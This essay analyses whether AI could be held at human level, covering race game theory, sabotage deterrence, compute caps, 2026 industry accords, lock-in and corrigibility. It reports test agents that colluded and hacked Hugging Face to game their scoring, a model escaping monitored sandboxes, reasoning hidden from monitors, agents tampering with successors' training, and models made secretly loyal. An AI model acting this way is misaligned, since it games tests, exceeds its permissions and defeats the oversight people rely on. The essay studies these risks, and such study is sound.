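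This compromise is some evidence for Karnofsky, since millions of people want an agent that still asks first. But it could easily weaken over time. Someone who has approved forty sensible purchases will probably not read the next request very carefully, and may soon look for a setting that turns the requests off.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a harder test of whether agents with bounded tasks stay within bounds. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given one often started looking for a way to cheat.

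The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they could not do. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

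The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They joined it because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Most of the agents in the test never took part in the attack, probably more for lack of opportunity than out of restraint. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. These counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, which they admit were often unreliable.

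This incident does not refute Karnofsky, because the systems did not start out as tools. OpenAI had built them to act on their own and had asked them to hack something. If a tool had proposed breaking into another company to find out how a test was marked, someone would presumably have rejected the proposal.

The incident is more troubling for Drexler's model. Every agent had a narrow task, but that did not limit what it would do to complete the task. Drexler also argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, which may be true of systems that differ and have conflicting goals. But here hundreds of agents ran on a few models and faced the same obstacle, and the isolation meant to keep them apart failed. The attack also began in an internal test, the kind of work Drexler thought people could safely leave to run fast under general monitoring.

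OpenAI could have prevented the attack by requiring a person to approve every action that reached beyond the test. But tens of thousands of agents were running for days, and reviewers could have kept up only if the agents had done far less. A developer that accepts this delay has a slower and less profitable product than a rival that doesn't. Machines would therefore remain tools only while developers kept choosing to accept this disadvantage, or while governments made them do so, as under the physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan to permit only tools.

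## Could developers and governments hold AI at human level?

A developer that makes its machines wait for human approval falls behind rivals that don't, and one that stops improving its machines once they reach human level would fall much further behind. If no technical limit keeps ability at that level, people would have to hold it there themselves, and the human-level world would last at most as long as they kept doing so.

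### Two developers who would both rather stop

Suppose two developers have just built machines that reach human level. Each can hold, which means selling its current machines without building more capable ones, or continue developing them. If both hold, each gets 3 points. If only one continues, it takes most of the customers and gets 4, and the other gets 1. If both continue, they spend heavily just to keep up with each other, and each gets 2.

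A does better by continuing whether B holds (4 points instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held. A promise to hold doesn't help, because each developer still gains by breaking it.

This version leaves out the danger that a more capable machine might escape everyone's control. We can include it by subtracting 2 points from both developers whenever either continues. A developer that held back also loses the points because it faces the same danger.

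| | Points for A and B, no shared danger | Points for A and B, with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A continues alone | 4 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Both continue | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Now A is better off holding if B holds, because 3 is more than 2. But if B continues, A is still better off continuing, because 0 is more than −1. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither developer can improve on by changing course alone. Either both hold or both continue, depending on what each expects the other to do.

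With these numbers, A should hold if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold. More generally, if the danger takes *d* points from each developer, A should hold when it thinks the probability that B holds is above 1/*d*. That threshold is 25% when *d* is 4 and 80% when *d* is 1.25. If *d* is less than 1, A should continue no matter how much it trusts B.

Developers may also disagree about *d*. If B puts it at half a point, B will continue. A will then continue too, however high its own estimate, because holding alone would not prevent the danger. Inspections wouldn't help, since A already knows what B will do. Someone would have to change B's estimate or its incentives.

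The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to trust the others to hold AI at human level. If there are ten, and each is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all nine of a developer's rivals do is only 63%.

Developers might hold even without a shared danger if they face the same choice every year. Suppose that after one breach, the other developer never holds again. The developer that broke the agreement then gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later year, so a breach is a bad choice for a patient company. Many ordinary cartels and ceasefires last this way. But the threat works only if there are later years in which to retaliate. If a one-year lead were enough to reach superintelligence, as in Cotra's extrapolation, the developer that broke the agreement might never suffer those losses.

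### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Trust is easier if rivals can check on each other. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that in a race with no agreement, knowing more about rivals can raise the risk of disaster.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

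A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, teams differ widely in ability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

A team that lowers its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, its AI is a little more likely to cause a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

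The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge does harm here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. If all abilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, which is just low enough to make the runner-up give up. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about abilities cannot adjust its safety level to a close race.

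However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own abilities and µ is high. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low.

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case. With five teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk in the table from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers.

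The model gives developers no option to stop, which is an important limitation when applying it to an agreement. In the two-developer game, A can safely hold only if it has good evidence that B is holding. Information about rivals may therefore be indispensable to companies that are trying to agree, even if it harms companies that are simply racing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

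Companies that reveal their progress without committing to anything create an awkward middle case. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is led by AI and encouraged its competitors to do the same. An agreement would need such figures, but until there is one, rivals can also use them to see how far behind they are.

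The model's assumption that caution only slows a team down is probably too pessimistic. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers will lose customers, so some safety work helps a company compete.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that do not trust each other might instead hold each other back by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence capable of disarming it. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, by hacking the computers that train the AI or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. Each side would expect this, so neither would try to build one.

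They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on which projects would provoke an attack and how the response would escalate, and to put large data centres far from cities.

Deterrence is attractive because it requires neither trust nor very reliable sabotage. Suppose that in the first version of the game, successful sabotage cuts the reward for continuing alone from 4 points to 1. If sabotage works with probability *q*, continuing alone is worth 4 − 3*q* points on average, which is less than the 3 points for holding when *q* is above one-third.

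But a government has to know when to attack. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas AI research advances gradually, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Spies would also face the problem Ord describes, that no one can tell from a few months of data which path AI is on. A rival could notice an intelligence explosion too late, or bomb a data centre because of a single quarter of fast progress.

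Sabotage also delays a developer without removing what it has learned. A developer that loses a training run can start again, and one that expects attacks has good reason to spread its work over many hidden sites, which would make each round of sabotage harder than the last.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Anthony Aguirre's chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways a race could end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to race, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects attacks on training runs or chip factories to continue until the two sides can no longer race or can no longer attack, which probably means a catastrophic war.

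Sabotage does not always lead to war. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in its nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and losing some centrifuges did not threaten the state's survival. A nuclear power that believed it was about to lose control of its future might react differently.

Chan and colleagues want countries to make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research. Clear warnings would prevent some accidents, though a government that issues one may feel obliged to act on it. Deterrence might hold AI near human level for some time, but a single misjudgement could start a war.

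### Limits on compute, liability and a forbidden combination

Aguirre (2025), who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would rather rely on law. In *Keep the Future Human*, he wants governments to prevent the development of AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of things a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does mental work.

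AI with only one or two of these properties could be very powerful and still be a tool. A chess program is intelligent but narrow. A system that answers medical, legal and engineering questions is general and intelligent, but it only responds to questions. Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines with the same combination could replace them entirely.

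The first measure would require developers to report how much compute they use to train and run AI, and governments would cap both. The cap on running AI matters because a developer could gain a great deal from faster machines and more copies, even without better training. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies. The chips could also contain locks, like the security features in phones.

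A second measure is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It would apply to systems that combine the three properties, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. A company deciding whether to sell an agent that runs a client's whole business or a tool that drafts the client's contracts would have a financial reason to sell the tool.

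But liability works poorly for the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $50 trillion of damage, so the extra $49 trillion doesn't deter it. This is presumably why Aguirre also wants caps, and wants developers to prove they can control the most dangerous systems before building them.

The plan would probably stop the world short of HLMI. Machines that can do every job must be able to run a building site or a political campaign, which takes considerable autonomy. A collection of narrow systems might do these jobs together, as Drexler imagined, but regulators would then have to decide when the collection counted as one autonomous system. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse are already general and act without being asked. Someone would have to set a limit on autonomy, and companies would build right up to it.

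Aguirre points out that countries have refused to pursue other technologies, including space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These examples show that restraint is possible, but the temptation was smaller. By Aguirre's own account, AI companies are after a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and few firms ever expected to earn anything like that from bioengineering humans.

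### Why a compute limit wears out

A cap on training compute also gets weaker every year, because developers learn to get the same result with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026 at 700-fold, meaning that a developer in 2026 needed one seven-hundredth of the compute used in 2019 to reach the same result. That averages about 2.55-fold a year.

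Suppose regulators somehow know how much compute it takes to train a system well above human level, and set the limit 100 times lower. After one year, training that system takes only 39 times the limit, and after three years, 6 times. After about five years, developers can train it within the limit. A limit 1,000 times lower would last about seven and a half years, and each further factor of ten adds only another two and a half.

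Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but to stay 100 times below the requirement, they would have to cut it by about 61% every year. After ten years it would be nearly 12,000 times lower. If the first limit allowed a training run on 100,000 chips, the last would allow a run of the same length on about nine. Governments can monitor a few enormous data centres, but finding every office with ten chips would be harder.

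The figure of 700 is for matching GPT-2's performance at predicting text. Nobody knows if the compute needed for a machine above human level would fall at the same rate, so five years is an illustration rather than a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would have to consider what models can do with their training, and whether gains at one scale carry over to another.

If researchers have to train large models to discover better methods, a cap on large training runs could also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. But automated researchers might find many improvements with small experiments. If efficiency rose 6.5-fold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold margin would be gone in two and a half years. A limit on compute would therefore last much longer if governments also restricted automated AI research.

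The longer a cap lasts, the more its failure would matter, because developers would keep accumulating better methods and chips that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. The first developer to ignore the cap could then make years of progress in one training run, with far less warning than if progress had been continuous.

### What companies and governments had promised by December 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI progress should be slower. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the agreement began with an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned that rogue agents might take over the whole internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, or at least its general direction.

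None of them promised to hold AI at human level. Amodei wants to "pace" development, but said that without China's cooperation, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead before Chinese projects overtook them. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones. If Chinese developers are about as far behind, American companies could spend sixteen months on a year's worth of progress before losing their lead. The four extra months would be useful for safety work, but development would be far from halted.

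Amodei also described agreements that rival powers might reach, from easiest to hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them as a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared tests of models before release; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

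A speed limit on AI would be somewhat harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but METR could not measure Anthropic's speed-up precisely even with the company's cooperation. An inspector with less access to a less willing developer would struggle to enforce a limit. Amodei's essay partly addresses this problem by committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

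David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were just another attempt to get rules that favoured them. But in the two-developer game, a company can sincerely want everyone to hold and still refuse to hold alone. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere company may do it and so would one that never meant to stop.

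Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary pact, the Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Trump called the single-page accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's Amodei called it "a start". The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

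In October the task force behind the accord told companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By 31 December, the first deadline, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, but it faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

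The accord does not cap compute, slow research or forbid any kind of system, so it does nothing directly to keep AI at human level. It could help mainly through its auditors. If they gained enough access to see how fast a company was advancing, and companies came to trust one another's auditors, a later agreement to hold AI at that level would be easier to check. It is doubtful that auditors hired by the companies they inspect will get that access, and companies may redact what the auditors find, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

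Proposals to regulate fully automated research go further. In an Associated Press report, Aguirre called letting AI improve itself with no people involved "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, require automated research to take place on computers cut off from the internet, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

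These rules would target the feedback loop and could leave people free to use human-level machines for everything else. But automated research is hard to separate from ordinary programming, because the same agent that fixes a bug in a bank's software can fix one in a training program. A company could also evade the rules by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence, put more emphasis on making society resilient. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

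### Would the public support a halt?

Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities also don't want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them at work.

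This support makes regulation more likely, and Berkowitz reports that some legislators begged the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. But people who think AI is developing too fast may not agree on what to do about it. Some would accept no more than a few months of extra testing. A permanent hold would also mean giving up whatever better machines might have discovered, and voters might be less willing to support one if those discoveries included a treatment for their own illness.

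A limit at human level would also have to survive changes of government, in the United States and elsewhere. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An American president who wanted to stop at human level might therefore have the support of most American voters but still have to persuade governments whose citizens saw less reason to stop.

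## Are aligned and misaligned superintelligence the only possible ends?

If agreements to stop eventually fail and no technical limit halts progress instead, machines will become superintelligent. Many people who expect this think the world will then settle permanently into one of two states, depending on whether the superintelligence's aims fit what people want.

A superintelligence must be either aligned or misaligned by definition, since its aims either fit human interests or don't. It is less obvious that a single superintelligence would decide the outcome, or that the outcome would be permanent.

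### Why some people expect exactly two ends

A superintelligence that was far enough ahead of its rivals could break into their computers, take their customers or stop them from finishing their own machines. How much a head start matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI ability doubles once a year, a developer with a four-month lead is about 26% ahead, which is probably not enough to overpower anyone. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its machines 16 times as capable as its rivals'. A single winner is therefore much more likely after an intelligence explosion than after steady progress.

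The winner would have good reason to keep its goals unchanged. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect both themselves and their goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is to play chess would resist being given the goal of playing draughts as well, because it can predict that it would then play less chess, which is a loss by its current goal. Omohundro expected almost all systems to behave like this, though he discussed some exceptions and described the drives as tendencies that exist "unless explicitly counteracted".

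Stable goals alone would not make an outcome permanent. Dictators have firm goals, but they die, and their successors want other things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change. A digital institution could store its founding instructions in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. If the instructions were unclear in a new situation, it could run a preserved copy of an earlier AI system and ask what the founders meant. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

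*What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, under which an AI's values are locked in if it forms a singleton and those values never change. "Singleton" is Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

If all of this is right, the first superintelligence to get far enough ahead puts the world in an absorbing state, and only its aims determine which one. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, but feasibility doesn't make it inevitable. Some person or machine would have to want it and be strong enough to impose it.

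### A chain with two ends

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the ends being permanent. Suppose that in each year of the human-level stage, the world has a 6% chance of moving to an aligned superintelligence and a 4% chance of moving to a misaligned one, and that it never leaves either.

The human-level stage has a 90% chance of surviving each year, so after 20 years it still exists in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of cases. By then about 53% have reached the aligned end and 35% the misaligned one. To find the final share of aligned cases, we add up the chances of getting there in the first year, the second year and so on:

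0.06 + 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.9² × 0.06 + … = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60%

The share of cases that reach the aligned end depends only on the ratio of the two yearly chances. If a slowdown halves both, to 3% for aligned and 2% for misaligned, the human-level stage lasts 20 years on average instead of 10, but the aligned share is still 60%. Delay improves the odds only if people use the time to change the ratio. If a slowdown with more safety research made the chances 3% and 1%, the aligned share would rise to 75%.

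The table shows what happens if the original model has another exit, or if one of its ends isn't permanent.

| Change to the model | Aligned after 100 years | Aligned in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% |
| A third permanent end, with a 2% chance each year | 50% | 50% |
| A 1% chance each year of returning from the misaligned end to the human-level stage | 75% | 100% |
| A 1% chance each year of slipping from the aligned end to the misaligned one | 24% | 0% |

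Adding a third possible end reduces the share of cases that reach each of the other two proportionally. A small chance of leaving one of the two ends matters far more in the long run, because the other is then the only absorbing state and every case eventually reaches it. If the world can leave the misaligned end, it takes 83 years on average to reach the aligned one.

People could hardly recover from a misaligned superintelligence that had killed them all, but they might recover from one that had taken over much of the economy and then made a serious mistake. Whether the aligned end is permanent depends on whether an aligned machine stays aligned as it changes and builds its successors.

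### Could alignment repair itself?

The most hopeful answer is based on corrigibility. A corrigible AI system helps people notice and correct its mistakes, including mistakes in its aims. It keeps people informed, doesn't manipulate them and lets them switch it off.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training language models on human feedback, argues that corrigibility tends to strengthen itself. Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so their successors inherit any distortion in those preferences. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences. It may be slightly wrong about what those are, but it knows the overseer would want the error to shrink. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small misstep leads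 back to the path instead of causing a fall.

Christiano's argument is also a reply to Omohundro. People have preferences about whether a machine protects its goals from change, and a machine that acts on their current wishes will let them change those goals. Omohundro treated such machines as a somewhat odd exception, whereas Christiano expects them to be typical of powerful AI. A machine that cooperates only because it shares people's long-term values is much less safe, since a slight difference in values could turn it into an adversary.

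Put more exactly, alignment repairs itself if each generation of machines removes errors faster than it adds them. Suppose the first generation's aims are off by 10 on some scale, and each new generation keeps a fraction *k* of the old error and adds 2 of its own:

new error = *k* × old error + 2

If *k* is 0.5, the error falls to 7, then 5.5, and settles at 4, so aligned AI is a stable state in the full sense, like a marble in a bowl. If *k* is 1.2, the error passes 100 in the eleventh generation. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect *k* to be below 1.

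*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system's only objective should be to empower a designated person or group to guide and correct it. Developers wouldn't have to specify human values in advance, but they would have to choose whom the system obeys.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to automated research. It argues that people only have to align one slightly more capable system, which aligns the next, and so on, so they never have to align a machine vastly smarter than they are. The first system only has to follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert about a year; it needn't be safe to put in charge of the world. One of those projects could be to build a system that follows instructions on two-year projects.

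The older system would need some way to check work that was beyond it. Many copies could grade one project together, or they could set problems whose answers they already knew. For example, they could collect difficult forecasting questions from the past and hide the outcomes from the system they were training.

MIRI's book replies that a machine clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that a human-level one couldn't solve it. The essay answers that thousands of fast copies of a trustworthy researcher could get a lot done even if none of them were a genius. That seems right about the amount of research, but the copies still have to be trustworthy. A commenter on the essay recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. People grading an argument that a new AI system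 is safe could be fooled in the same way.

Every handover in a long series of successors also has to work. If each has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is only 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. The odds would improve if later machines were better at alignment or could repair a bad handover, and worsen if they were good at hiding one.

### The errors that tests don't find

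*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) gives the most detailed case against self-repair. Gillen imagines engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, although it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea. They soon fix the leaks and the poor steering, but further tests there teach them almost nothing about salt, metal fatigue or enormous waves, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

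For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has worked on ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. It might then discover desires it had no reason to consider before, or decide that some of its good habits make no sense. Earlier tests wouldn't reveal this. The system might want to warn its developers, but Gillen expects it to be little better than they are at predicting how it will change.

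Training makes the problem worse. When developers see bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train the model against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but the developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

We can add this to the model of errors by supposing that half of the initial error and half of each new error are visible. Developers halve the visible part every generation, but the hidden part accumulates. After twenty generations, the visible error has fallen from 5 to about 2, while the hidden error has risen from 5 to 25. The tests show steady improvement even though the total error has almost tripled.

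A model that nearly always obeys may also be far from a good design, and might need a completely different architecture before people could rely on it. The results of such a large change could be unpredictable, and the new model could fall outside Christiano's ravine.

Gillen thinks this iterative approach is nearly certain to fail, which seems too confident. The estimate comes from imagining faults that would pass every test, and Gillen admits that an inventive person can imagine plenty of implausible ones. Better tools for looking inside models could also reveal some of these faults.

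### What researchers found in 2026

Some training does affect more than the behaviour it targets. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why. The ordinary remedy, training directly on cases like those in the test, improved scores on the test but not results on separate audits, much as Gillen would predict.

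It is not clear how often the better kind of training works. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

AI systems can already do some of this repair work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. On its own, it searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models. In all ten cases it improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. This supports the idea that machines can help align other machines, at least where a benchmark can detect the fault. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring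 the success of alignment research is enormously difficult.

The hidden errors may be getting harder to find. Developers often monitor an AI agent by having another model read its actions and the reasoning it writes down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

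*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Monitoring written reasoning would reveal none of the thinking behind such answers.

The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and even so it refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing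 by itself.

Good behaviour in today's models is therefore limited evidence about later generations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Handing the research over

Self-repair matters most when machines build their successors, and companies are already moving in that direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the work of building AI into carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions. Pistillo and colleagues think AI companies are close to letting AI carry out the research. For example, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

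People have also handed over most of the reviewing. Each week, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. But people still choose the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model, although in one recent Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment.

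Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training data, or with the tests meant to detect the problem. The successor would inherit the bad aims and be better at hiding them. In the model of errors, the agent would be deliberately keeping *k* above 1. The cycle could begin without an intelligence explosion, though faster progress would leave people less time to notice it.

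Existing tests might not catch such an agent. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company could therefore hand its research to a misaligned system by mistake, even if the system had scored well on the tests. This does not mean that today's agents are sabotaging their successors.

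For now, it seems safest to treat alignment as something that has to be maintained. People and machines are good at removing the faults they can see, but no one has shown that the faults they miss shrink from one generation of machines to the next.

### Several superintelligences, or a few people in charge

The two-ends argument also assumes a single winner. If progress is steady and the leading developers are only months apart, several could reach superintelligence without any being able to stop the others. Each machine might obey a different government or company. Drexler's world of bounded services would be even less centralised, because it might contain no machine with aims of its own.

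Rival superintelligences could divide resources, trade and deter one another, much as states do. This could last if defence were easier than attack. If whoever struck first would probably win, each side would worry that the others were about to strike, and one might start a war out of fear alone.

The number of rivals matters too. Suppose each holder of such power has a 0.1% chance of starting a catastrophic war in any year. With nine holders, as many as there are nuclear powers today, the chance of getting through fifty years without one is 64%. With a thousand holders, the chance of getting through a single year is 37%.

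The rivals might build another machine to enforce a peace treaty. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that neither side could be allowed to correct this machine at will, or the treaty would bind nobody. The machine could answer to a court instead, but then someone would have to create a court that both sides trust. If the rivals managed this, they could make their compromise permanent using the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe. Most people might find the result acceptable, even though it would fully match nobody's aims.

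A single superintelligence could also obey a few people. If it did exactly what the head of one company wanted, it would be aligned with that person and perhaps badly misaligned with everyone else. Developers may find this easier to achieve than alignment with all of humanity, because a machine can follow orders without working out what would be good for the world. The people who run AI projects may also prefer to give the orders themselves. A small group could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to its successors.

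Corrigibility does not prevent this. A corrigible machine helps its overseer stay in control, whoever that overseer is. The overseer could change the machine's values, but its chain of command might be locked in. The ruler's heirs could still choose to share power, unless the ruler had told the machine never to let them.

Alignment can also be partial. Suppose a superintelligence makes every important decision, expands the economy a millionfold and leaves people 0.1% of the output, which would be a thousand times what the whole world produces today. Some would call this a wonderful outcome and others a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control in a similar way without any superintelligence. A lasting halt at human level would be another end, but an agreement that could fail in any year belongs in the chain as a delay.

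### Why solved alignment might not be enough

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the focus on alignment is a mistake. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever uses it. Machines that understand nature well enough to cure diseases will also understand how to cause them. They might discover what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most or all of humanity.

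No one knows whether such a recipe exists, but Nielsen gives some candidates. One is a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, whose molecules are the mirror images of natural ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. Some people would want to use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of its nerve gas to kill over four million people.

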